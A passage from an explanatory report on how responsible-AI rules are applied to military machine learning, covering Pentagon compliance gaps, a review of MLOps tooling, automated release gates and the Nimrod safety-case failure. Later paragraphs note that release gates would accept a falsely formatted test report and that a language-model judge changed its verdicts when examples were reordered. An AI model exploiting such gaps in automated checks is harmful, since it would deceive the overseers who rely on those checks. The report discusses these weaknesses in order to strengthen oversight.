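Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that officials acknowledge AI projects do not always closely follow the Defense Department's own guidelines. The ten projects in the GAO report discussed earlier included systems for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage, which are similar to the invented detector.

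In civilian research, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, November 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools and processes that put responsible-AI principles into working pipelines. The review started with 2,590 database records and excluded studies that discussed principles without a practical mechanism. The remaining studies described many prototypes and controlled experiments, but few tests in real production and fewer still over a long period. The review calls the difference between what researchers propose and what developers do the "aspiration–practice gap".

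Two of the studies measured that gap in open-source software. One examined 85 projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Their developers regularly logged training scores and system performance, but rarely the results of those tools. The other examined 53,925 projects and found that developers were much more likely to adopt simple tools for tracking experiments than tools for detecting drift or checking a model after deployment. Tracking tools help a developer the same day, while monitoring often requires changes to the whole pipeline.

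The research is also uneven across the pipeline. In the review, about 30 studies dealt with monitoring and only one with labelling. Human oversight received less attention than audit and compliance, and few studies explained how to assign responsibility or include human decisions in the process. An army would therefore find the fewest proven methods for dealing with bad labels and with analysts who trust a model too much.

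These findings warrant some caution. The two reviewers often disagreed about which studies to include. Their agreement when reading full papers was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the disagreements by discussion, but another team might have chosen a different set of 44 studies. Public code also shows little about what companies or armies do on private systems, and the review did not focus on military use. Still, its findings are consistent with the American evidence that writing a framework is much easier than getting people to use it.

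Some of the reviewed systems try to close the gap by having the pipeline check the rules. A release gate blocks deployment if a required test result or signature is missing, and some gates apply stricter rules to higher-risk models. Such gates should work well for the TORC properties, since a computer can easily check a hash or compare a score with a limit. They work less well for legal or moral judgements, which people have to turn into rules before a computer can apply them. A gate would also accept a false test report if it were in the right format.

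### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A serious objection to safety cases is that people write them to obtain approval, after deciding that the system is safe. One example is the RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its contractor and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

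Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. It had missed the main fire dangers and left many of the hazards it identified unresolved. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the document as a formality. Having it was worse than having no safety case, because it gave them a reason to stop looking for hazards.

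Machine learning could make this worse. AMLAS alone produces 34 pieces of evidence for one model, and an army that retrains every four weeks would have to update them 13 times a year. Staff under that pressure will copy the previous version and change the date. Nirujan and colleagues describe a similar problem in civilian projects, where documentation gradually stops matching the code, data and models. Language models could write the missing text in seconds, making it even harder to tell whether anyone had thought about it.

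Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the related criticism that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A team writing the detector's case would naturally mention the 1,235 vehicles the detector found on open ground before the 75 it missed under trees or nets.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, but rename them "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand, proportionate to the danger, and produced by people who know the equipment. Without a written argument, people usually rely on an unwritten one, which nobody can check. The Nimrod review could identify the errors partly because the reasoning was written down.

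An army can reduce the danger by giving a separate team the job of proving the main claim false and rewarding it for finding faults. It can also have the pipeline update routine evidence, such as hashes and test scores, so that people spend their time on the assumptions. Each claim can also have a condition that cancels it. For example, if the detector missed 12 of 69 confirmed vehicles, the claim about recall would lapse and the restrictions agreed in advance would take effect without waiting for a new document.

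Automatic review also needs to be checked. Nirujan and colleagues cite research in which a language model acting as a judge changed its verdict when someone rearranged the examples. The Army's plan to have commercial models help assess security reports in Project Gatekeeper could have the same problem. A sensible precaution is to present the evidence in several orders and send any case with inconsistent verdicts to a person.

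The objection is strongest where a contract pays for a document and nobody loses anything if the document is wrong. An army can check whether its safety cases affect decisions by counting how often they have delayed, restricted or stopped a model. If it has approved 20 models and no safety case has changed a decision, the cases are probably just paperwork.
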